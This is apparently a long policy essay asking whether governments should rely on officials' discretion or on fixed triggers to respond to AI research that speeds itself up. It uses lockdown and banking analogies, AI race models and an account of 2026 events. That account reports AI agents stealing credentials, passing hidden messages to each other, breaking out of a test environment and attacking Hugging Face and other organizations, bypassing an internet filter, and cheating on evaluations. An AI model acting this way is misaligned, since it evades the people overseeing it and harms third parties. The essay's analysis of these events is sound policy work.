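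The 23,000 figure is an estimate from a model, and its critics have a reasonable case. People had begun to stay at home before the law required it. The statistician Simon Wood used death records to reconstruct when people were infected, and found that infections had probably begun to fall before the lockdown. If he is right, voluntary changes caused part of the fall that the estimate attributes to the lockdown, and locking down earlier would have saved fewer lives. The estimate also covers only the first wave. Some of the people saved by an earlier lockdown might have caught the virus in the autumn, although others would have been alive when vaccines arrived.

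These objections challenge the case for compulsion more than the case for acting early. If advice and fear had already slowed the virus by 23 March, earlier advice would probably have slowed it earlier. The Inquiry's weaker claim, that the government should have done something sooner, doesn't depend on the modelled number.

It is less clear whether ministers saw the danger. The report describes "a lack of information and a lack of urgency" (quoted in Fox, *UK’s Covid response was ‘too little, too late’*). Poor information would also have weakened an automatic trigger. Britain tested few people in early March, so a trigger based on confirmed cases would have relied on a large undercount. A trigger based on foreign outbreaks or intensive-care admissions would have avoided that problem, but somebody would have had to choose it before anyone knew how the new virus behaved.

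### Governments that acted early, and some that went too far

Other governments moved sooner without an automatic trigger. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Denmark announced on 11 March 2020, before its first recorded death, that it would close schools and much of its public sector. New Zealand also locked down before its first death from COVID-19. New Zealand's remoteness helped, and Taiwan had prepared its laws and agencies after the SARS epidemic of 2003. Still, these cases show that officials who are free to wait sometimes act early, even when the remedy is costly and its value uncertain.

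Officials with discretion have also acted too soon. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at an American army base, and President Gerald Ford backed a plan to vaccinate the whole population. His advisers had feared that people would die while a vaccine went unused. More than 40 million people received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the campaign after reports that some recipients had developed a paralyzing nerve disorder.

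During Covid-19, many Americans objected that governors used their emergency powers too widely or for too long. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists the limits that followed. The Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and the legislatures of Kentucky and Ohio also passed limits.

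These reforms are evidence of discontent, but they don't measure overreach. Cato itself calls them "unnecessarily partisan" because they came after the powers had been used. In Michigan, Pennsylvania and Kentucky, Republican legislatures faced Democratic governors. But in Ohio, a Republican-led legislature overrode a Republican governor's veto, so partisanship doesn't explain every case.

The reforms mostly limit how long a governor can keep emergency powers. They leave governors free to act in the first days, and they are weak evidence about whether the first lockdowns came too early or too late. An official can start late and then continue for too long. The UK Inquiry found that the lockdowns saved lives but did lasting harm, especially to children.

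### Which decisions get investigated

Many of these cases are well known because something went wrong. The Federal Reserve reviewed its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank after the bank had failed, and Britain held its inquiry after many people had died. Officials who waited and turned out to be right seldom face an inquiry, so most of their decisions leave little record. Alan Greenspan's decision to hold interest rates down in the late 1990s is a famous exception.

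A numerical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose supervisors notice warning signs at 100 banks and wait. Ninety banks recover and ten fail. Investigators study the ten failures and conclude in each case that supervisors should have acted sooner. Suppose also that acting early would have cost 1 unit per bank, or 100 in total, and prevented all ten failures. If each failure costs 5, waiting costs 50 and is the better policy, despite the investigators' findings. If each failure costs 20, waiting costs 200 and is the worse policy, even though ninety banks recovered.

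To tell which case applies, we need to count successes as well as failures, and compare the harm from a failure with the burden of acting. Preventing a catastrophe justifies many unnecessary interventions, but only if intervening actually prevents it.

Inquiries also examine premature action when it does visible harm, as the swine flu campaign did. They can defend restraint as well. Sweden avoided a general lockdown in 2020, and its official commission later judged that the government had been fundamentally right to rely mainly on advice, but that its first measures were too few and too late.

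Müller's study and the comparisons of capital buffers suffer much less from this kind of selection, because they cover countries regardless of whether a crisis followed. They therefore deserve more weight than the inquiries in judging whether the bias exists. But they don't show how much action would have been right.

### How strong and how regular the delay is

The evidence supports a bias toward acting too late, but its strength varies. It is most consistent when a measure would burden voters during good times, and stronger institutions seem to reduce it. It is weaker when officials have prepared for the danger or can already see the harm, and it disappears when action brings immediate relief. A limit on automated AI research would burden companies and their customers immediately, while its main benefit would be preventing a disaster that might not have happened anyway. It is therefore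 among the measures that officials are most likely to delay.

These records don't support the stronger claim that officials with discretion fail to respond at all. American authorities eventually closed the insolvent savings institutions, and Britain locked down. The length of the delay varied widely, and none of the studies measures the bias in a way that shows whether it exceeds the break-even level in the delegation model.

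If a measure of AI capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of only about 1.04 during a one-week delay, whereas a delay of that length in Britain in 2020 may have doubled the number of infections. During a two-year delay, the measure would grow by a factor of 64, and supervisors gave many insolvent savings institutions longer than that. At that pace of AI progress, officials as slow as the British government in 2020 would still have time to respond, but officials as slow as the savings and loan supervisors would not. If progress sped up, even a delay as short as Britain's could be too long.

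## Do politics and the AI race make inaction reliable?

Officials who oversee AI have to worry that a rival country will pull ahead while they act, which is rarely a concern for those who oversee banks or epidemics. Critics of discretion argue that this worry, together with ordinary politics, will keep AI officials from responding to self-acceleration.

### Two versions of the race

Suppose two countries each choose between pausing automated AI research and racing ahead with it. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that pauses alone gets 0. The result depends on what a country gets by racing alone.

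| A country's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone brings an advantage | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if racing is dangerous even for the winner | 2 | 1 |

If a country that races alone gets 4, racing is better by exactly 1 whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if neither had raced. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

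If a lone racer gets only 2, each country does best to do what its rival does. This is a *stag hunt*, which can end with both countries pausing or both racing. If a country thinks its rival will pause with probability p, it expects 3p from pausing and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should pause if p is above one half.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a law that forces one country to pause lowers that country's payoff by 1 whatever the other country does. An official who refuses to pause therefore serves the country's interests, and a legislature that cared equally about those interests would refuse too. Race pressure affects both, so it needn't create the difference in aims that the delegation model treats as bias, though lobbying and elections can. Race pressure alone therefore gives countries a reason to reach an agreement, but it is a poor reason for one country to bind its own officials.

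A conditional rule does better. Suppose one country commits itself to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. The rival then gets 3 if it pauses and 1 if it races, so it pauses. But once it has paused, the first country could get 4 by breaking its promise and racing. An official with discretion would be tempted to do so, and a rival that foresaw this would never pause. So a binding rule can get both countries to pause when discretion can't, for the reason Kydland and Prescott gave, but only if the rule depends on the rival's conduct and the rival believes it.

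In the stag hunt, nobody gains by breaking such a promise, but each country lacks confidence in the other. One can provide it by publicly pausing first. If the rival also sees the danger, it will follow, because pausing together is worth 3 to it and racing alone is worth 2. If the rival believes that racing alone is worth 4, it will race, and the country that paused gets 0. Pausing first is therefore worth more than racing together if the chance that the rival sees the danger is above one third. An official can order this pause as effectively as a statute can require it, and can end it if the rival doesn't follow.

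The right choice in the stag hunt also depends on what the rival does, which is an argument for discretion. If the rival is equally likely to pause or race, a law that fixes either choice in advance yields 1.5 on average. An official who sees the rival's choice first gets 3 or 1, which averages 2. The best remedy may also depend on the rival. A pause with mutual inspections might be best if the rival cooperates, but if the rival won't stop, a government might do better to protect its companies' models from theft and move computing power into defensive research. A legislature could make its rule depend on the rival's behavior, but it would have to define that behavior in advance and find a way to measure research that another country keeps secret.

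### What the models of AI races add

Company leaders talk as if they were in a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so", and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a pause. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. The exchange is weak evidence of what either man would do, because a company gives up nothing by saying such things.

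*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers an older model of why competition might reduce caution. In it, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. The model also includes enmity between teams, e, where 0 means a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 means it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

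If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

s = µ/(en),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If two teams halve their enmity, it falls to zero.

Knowing each other's capabilities makes disaster more likely. When every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team wins and takes only as much care as its lead allows, with a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. This knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% for two teams with full enmity, and from zero to 42% for two teams with half that enmity.

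This result is in tension with proposals to make AI companies disclose more about automated research. But the teams in the model choose their safety levels once and can't react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can. Each firm keeps developing its technology until it decides to stop for good. More development raises a firm's profits but also risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Roughly, if another year of work would raise profits by 20% and carry a 10% risk of disaster, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 30%, it would rather stop, provided the rival stops too.

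If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the extra profit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and do the same. If they find out slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. The outcome also depends on trust. If each firm thinks the other is quite likely to be a fanatic who never stops, both always race to disaster. With moderate trust, it is possible that both stop immediately or that both race endlessly, and finding out faster can do harm because it tempts each firm to wait until the other has stopped.

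A second paper, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms slow down and speed up again. A safety standard rises steadily as research on safety advances, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's technology runs ahead of it. Suppose that the yearly risk is a constant λ whenever a firm is ahead of the standard. If both firms start level with the standard, keeping pace with it is worth more to them than racing only if

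λ ≥ (1 − g)k,

where g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, and k is the yearly growth in profits when both race. If safety research moves at half the top speed and racing raises profits by 10% a year, the firms prefer to race together at any risk of disaster below 5% a year.

That alarming amount of risk arises because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint is easier to sustain if firms also care about the harm to society. A government should care about that harm, so it should want to slow down at a much lower level of risk than a company does.

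Their main result is that low risk leads to racing, high risk to pacing, and intermediate risk can lead to either. Concealment makes pacing harder, because a firm that hides its best systems can build a large lead before its rival responds. So disclosure helps when competitors can respond to one another's moves, but may hurt when they can't.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results may apply to competition between the United States and China. In their models, even players who care only about winning sometimes stop, so race pressure doesn't make inaction inevitable. But those players all know how large the risk is, while real governments disagree about it. A government that thinks the risk is small will see a prisoner's dilemma where its rival sees a stag hunt.

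### The United States in 2026

The American government used its discretion on AI quickly in June 2026. On June 12, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from that model and a related one, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, the company understood that officials feared there was a way around a safeguard that stops Fable 5 from finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

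Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models* reports that the company had only hours to comply and the order also covered the company's foreign employees. The government later let more than 100 trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again and lifted the whole order on June 30.

This order shows that politics and the AI race don't always stop officials from acting against a leading AI company, but it doesn't show that they would act against self-acceleration. The order kept a capable system away from foreigners, which helps a country stay ahead, whereas a limit on automated research would slow the country down. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Officials may find it easier to restrict a company they are already fighting.

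The government's response to the summer's accidents was much milder. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three organizations. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers:

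- internal controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical threats and keep them out of systems they shouldn't enter
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor
- a committee of independent board members that reviews the audits and makes the company fix what they find.

The Accord has no formal means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four layers limits how much research a company may automate or sets out a response if progress speeds up.

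The administration has been open about why it is reluctant to regulate AI. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump pointed to the AI race in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

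The Accord did lead to some work. Officials met the signatories on December 3 and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same January date.

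Other parts of the government have been more active. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation of several AI companies and may force executives to testify. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a new Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4 to coordinate federal policy. A report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force. Its tasks include advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). These bodies could give officials the information and legal tools needed in an emergency, but none has yet restricted automated research.

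### The European Union's unused power

The European Commission has broader formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one, and fine a company that refuses. The Act allows the Commission to use these powers but never requires it to, so they are discretionary.

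By early December, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins but had not opened formal proceedings. It had convened its panel of scientific experts on October 9, before questioning the companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the first test of the rules. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the companies' answers arrived on November 24. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

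The attack on Hugging Face took place in mid-July, so even if the Commission opens proceedings in December, about five months will have passed. A measure of AI capability that doubles every four months grows by a factor of about 2.4 in that time. Investigators need time to be fair to the companies, and five months is quick for a first case under a new law, but it would be a slow response to an acceleration.

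The law may cause more of this delay than any lack of will. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some experts hold that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face.

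Even on the official's broad reading, this is a poor basis for responding to self-acceleration. A company could use an unreleased model to speed up its research for months without any escape. Sources close to the Commission point out that companies must also assess the risks of their internal research, so it is unclear whether the Commission has the legal power to act early. If it doesn't, a trigger that required it to act would run into the same limit.

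### The American talks with China

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The two countries had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

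The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. Days earlier, Washington had tightened limits on China's access to AI chips, a move that CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts among the threats to the two countries' truce.

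The models show how these policies work against each other. In the version by Armstrong and colleagues where capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. Chip limits may lengthen the American lead, which would let American companies be more careful, but if the limits also double enmity, the lead must double to keep safety at the same level. The warning channel lets each government see slightly more of what the other is doing, which could help them stop together, but neither can learn from it how much research the other has automated unless they agree to reveal it.

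The only kind of rule that would help in a prisoner's dilemma is a commitment to pause if the other side does. Neither country has made that commitment, but they have started to build some of what it would require.

### Companies that paused

The companies' own conduct is harder to reconcile with the claim that inaction is reliable. OpenAI and Anthropic compete more directly than any two governments do, yet both stopped valuable work in 2026 even though no law required it.

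OpenAI first responded to its agents' misuse of an internal system with narrow fixes. According to the OpenAI staff timeline that Clark retells in *Import AI 468*, agents in training discovered that they could write files to an internal software store and began leaving each other messages there. When the traffic caused an outage, OpenAI cancelled the stolen credentials, deleted the messages and repaired the flaw. The agents then found another way in and attacked OpenAI's own systems, and later Hugging Face. METR, which investigated the attack in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

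OpenAI paused on a larger scale only after the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had stopped for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI began to release its new model, GPT-6 Astra, less than a week later.

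Clark also repeats a complaint by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that OpenAI apparently kept training the same model that had learned to break in. Clark stresses that he doesn't know whether this is true. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.

Anthropic's pause followed harm as well. In evaluations going back to April, its models had broken into three organizations because a testing partner had mistakenly given them access to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes a halt to outside cybersecurity tests and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. Its other research continued. The company paused even though in February it had withdrawn an advance pledge to do so.

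In September OpenAI acted on a smaller warning. During a training run on September 20, an agent got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that OpenAI ended that run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in its new safeguards. This pause was broader than the one in August and came after several incidents, but before any damage on the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

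The clearest case of acting before harm is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company dropped the plan because the model did not reliably keep to what it was allowed to do. The decision was open-ended but covered only the release. A company can still use an unreleased model for research, so shelving a release needn't slow the feedback loop.

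The companies took these measures to keep control of their agents, not to address self-acceleration. The pauses slowed research as a side effect.

### What company restraint shows about governments

These companies paused even though a week's delay loses them customers and possibly their lead, so race pressure does not make restraint impossible. A government would lose less from a short pause at one company than the company itself would. Officials can also see from these voluntary pauses that stopping is feasible.

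But a company deciding whether to pause has advantages over a government. It can read its agents' logs, switch off its own machines the same day, and restart them when it likes. A company whose agents break into other firms also has strong selfish reasons to stop, because it can expect lawsuits and investigations and can't sell a model that ignores its instructions. Self-acceleration instead gives a company an incentive to continue, because it wants faster research until something goes wrong.

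In Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the weekend in September when Amodei called for slower progress and the heads of OpenAI, Google's AI work and xAI agreed within a day. He still thinks competition could make a slowdown unlikely.

Restraint by companies can also encourage governments to wait. If OpenAI stops on its own when its agents misbehave, an official can argue that no order is necessary, and the Accord is built on that idea. But a politician who wants a limit can now quote industry leaders. Some critics suspect that the companies want regulation that keeps smaller competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting safety fears create such a "moat".

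### The fear of too much action

Other critics worry that officials will use their discretion too readily. In October 2026 the Cato Institute published an argument for limiting state governors' emergency powers before an AI emergency arises. Those powers mostly come from laws written for floods, fires and enemy attacks. Many of these laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and they let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement or seize private property.

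Politics may push officials toward action as well as away from it, because many voters fear advanced AI. The Cato Institute cites a poll in which 17% of Americans think it almost certain that advanced AI will destroy humanity, and another 46% think it significantly or moderately likely.

Cato wants an objective trigger, based on findings that outsiders can verify. Public anxiety or a company's internal warning without independent review wouldn't be enough. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short time, such as 14 days. Even if approved, it would expire after a fixed period, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would list the tools available for AI incidents and leave out the most drastic ones. A governor could still respond in the first hours of a crisis.

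Cato's trigger lets officials act only after it fires, whereas critics of discretion want a trigger that requires officials to act. A single law could do both by forbidding emergency measures below a threshold and requiring some response above it.

Cato suggests that before a governor can act, an independent technical body might have to find that an AI system had caused an incident, such as a disruption of the power grid. Self-acceleration might not cause such an incident until late, so the governor could be barred from acting while there was still time to slow it. A trigger based on measured research progress would avoid this problem, if independent experts had access to the companies' data. The 14-day limit also makes inaction the default whenever a legislature can't agree. That protects citizens from a governor who overreaches, but it would also end a justified pause.

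The June order against Anthropic shows what Cato's supporters fear, although it came from the federal government. Officials switched off a product with hundreds of millions of users while the government and the company were in open conflict, and Anthropic says it received the evidence only verbally. The *Financial Express* reports that the National Security Agency apparently lost access to Mythos as well. But the government reversed the order after 18 days, though no law required it to. Outsiders can't tell whether the order prevented a serious attack or merely punished a critic, and an independent finding would have helped them judge.

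Hasty officials may also choose a remedy because it is easy to impose, such as a ban on new data centers. Inspectors can see a building site, and voters understand the measure. But existing chips could still do automated research under a ban, and in Tadepalli's model a fixed amount of computing power only postpones an explosion. A ban would also hold back hospitals, banks and other businesses that need computing power, and might send the construction abroad.

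Preparation reduces this danger. IFP has published 23 policy ideas for automated AI research, which Clark describes as "low-regret", meaning they would be worth having even if no explosion came. They include greater transparency about automated research, more expertise in government, and faster work on ways to verify agreements. Clark compares the present situation to driving a car with an accelerator, no brake and hardly any instruments. An official who decided to stop in that situation would have only crude ways to do it.

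Officials may also do too little while the danger is abstract and too much after a disaster. The companies' pauses in 2026 mostly followed visible incidents, and governments might well react the same way, but with less precise measures.

### Is inaction reliable?

The record of 2026 doesn't show that politics and the AI race reliably produce inaction. An American order took two leading models offline within hours, and European officials are preparing formal proceedings against two of the leading companies. But these governments have so far avoided any compulsory limit on automated research, and in Washington race pressure is plainly part of the reason.

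Even this restraint is ambiguous evidence. Chan and colleagues judged that automation had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, so officials who impose no limit today may be right to wait. Nobody has yet seen what they would do if the danger were clear. The governments responded to the warning from the summer's accidents with voluntary promises, requests for information and talks. That suggests they will act late and mildly, much as bank supervisors and health ministers did.

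The case against discretion can rest on this weaker claim. In the earlier example with a pause and a cap, discretion beat a fixed remedy only if officials had at least a 71% chance of acting, or at least 29% if the wrong remedy did serious harm. Nothing governments did in 2026 supports 71% confidence that they would limit automated research in time, and the record is too short to show whether the chance is even 29%.

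## Do rules fixed in advance survive the same pressures?

The 71% and 29% figures assume that a government always carries out a rule once it has written one. Suppose instead that a law naming the remedy holds with probability q when the trigger fires, and that officials with discretion act with probability p. In the example with a pause and a cap, the law is then worth 60q and discretion 84p, so discretion wins if

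p > 0.71q.

If the law holds 70% of the time, discretion is the better choice when officials have only slightly more than an even chance of acting. The pressures that make officials less likely to act, such as an approaching election or a close rival, may also make the law less likely to hold. No government has yet had to keep or break a rule about AI self-acceleration, but AI companies have written such rules for themselves, and the European Union has already changed part of its AI law.

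### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, the company had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

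Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a changelog that lists several changes to the details before the pledge itself changed. In October 2024 the company replaced tests fixed in advance with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold, and extended the time between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching that level. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its next security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, and put that standard into force the same month.

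Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It said, for example, that fixed tests had gone out of date and that the models in question didn't warrant protection against those insiders. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such changes reflect learning or a retreat from commitments when the same company writes the standard and judges its own compliance.

The policy did have some effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the announcement of the later rewrite, recounts that in unclear cases the company applied the stricter safeguards without being sure that its models had passed the threshold. The company also found that it could do so at reasonable cost. So the rule held when following it was fairly inexpensive, which is little evidence that it would hold if a pause might lose the company its lead.

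On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the pledge. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### Uncertainty or competition?

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. And one company might not be able to achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. The announcement cites a report by the research organization RAND, which judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

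Version 3.4 states the competitive reason more directly. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. So Anthropic gave up the pledge because of a problem it expected, before the pledge had forced it to pause.

Uncertainty about safeguards explains only part of the change, because it gave Anthropic a reason to rewrite the pledge's requirements but didn't force it to drop the pause. In 2023 Anthropic left the higher safety levels largely undefined because it didn't know what they would require. It now considers lists of controls "overly rigid" and instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low, much like the safety case that Bengio and colleagues propose. A company could still keep a pledge to pause by refusing to train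 a model until it had such an argument.

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a significant lead over its competitors and can't yet show that it has contained catastrophic risk. It makes a similar promise if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show they have contained this risk and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Anthropic knows no more about adequate safeguards in these situations than in any other, but a delay wouldn't hand the lead to a less careful company, so whether the promise applies depends on competition.

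These promises resemble the conditional rule that could get both sides to pause in a prisoner's dilemma, but they are easy to escape. One promise depends on everyone's conduct, so it no longer applies if a single competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself.

Critics read the change more harshly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists complaints by Nathan Calvin, who says version 3 abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. Those decisions are evidence of good intentions, but Anthropic made them at its own discretion, so they don't show that a pledge would hold.

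Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had misread the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". He points out that Anthropic could always revise it, and that the text had always included a warning that the company might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This is a fair defense against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means the pledge never bound the company in the way Kydland and Prescott's argument requires. Anyone who had read the warning could foresee that the pledge would lapse once the race became close.

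### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI put its exit into the rule itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm, and how it prepares for them. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions:

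- It must rigorously confirm that the risks in the world have changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI requires 8, and a rival releases a dangerous system with safeguards at 3. The clause then lets OpenAI go down to 4. If the rival had adopted the same clause and also required 8, it couldn't have gone down to 3 while OpenAI stayed at 8. So companies that all follow the clause can't lower one another's standards. But one developer that ignores it can allow all the others to drop to just above its own level.

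The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI would apply it after the rival had released its system. Suppose that system creates a 5% chance of disaster, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add half a percentage point. OpenAI could reasonably call the increase small. But if ten companies reasoned the same way and each added half a point, the total risk would double to 10%.

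Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. But publishing the clause in advance has an advantage, because outsiders know what OpenAI thinks would justify weaker safeguards and can check whether it has happened. OpenAI would also break its own framework if it used the clause without telling the public.

OpenAI's announcement still had the same wording in June 2026, and that year OpenAI called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, it said it would rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may not last in this form.

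### A law changed before it applied

A binding law should be harder to abandon than a company policy. The European Union's AI Act was due to impose duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants, from August 2, 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause. They argued that the rules were unclear, overlapped with other laws and threatened Europe's ability to compete. Sweden's prime minister had also called for a pause.

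The European Commission proposed a delay that November. Its main reason was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, and many countries had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the law. Civil society groups saw the proposal as a concession to industry. Both accounts may be accurate, since companies that disliked the law could use the late standards as a respectable argument against its deadline.

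The European Parliament and the member states agreed to the delay. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties would have started. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

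The delay became law about eight months after it was proposed. It needed a majority in Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. Anthropic can change its policy much more easily. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The company can publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

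Supporters of the EU's deadline also had an advantage that supporters of Anthropic's pledge lacked. The duties would have applied if the negotiations had run a week longer, so the side that wanted a change had to hurry. Eight months is also long enough for a capability measure that doubles every four months to quadruple, so a law already in force when the trigger fired could govern the early part of an acceleration even if legislators started to repeal it at once. But legislators could move faster in an emergency, and a government can decline to enforce a law it hasn't repealed.

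The European case also shows the risk of rules that leave the remedy for later. The Act set general duties and relied on standards bodies to work out the details, which is sensible when nobody yet knows the best way to comply. But the bodies missed their deadlines, and the duties were delayed too. By contrast, the Commission's powers over the most capable general-purpose models took effect in August 2026.

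### One model, three readings

A company that finds a rule too burdensome doesn't have to repeal it if it can claim that the trigger never fired. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated on its tests. A model might cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours under an intermediate treatment. METR considered none of these figures robust.

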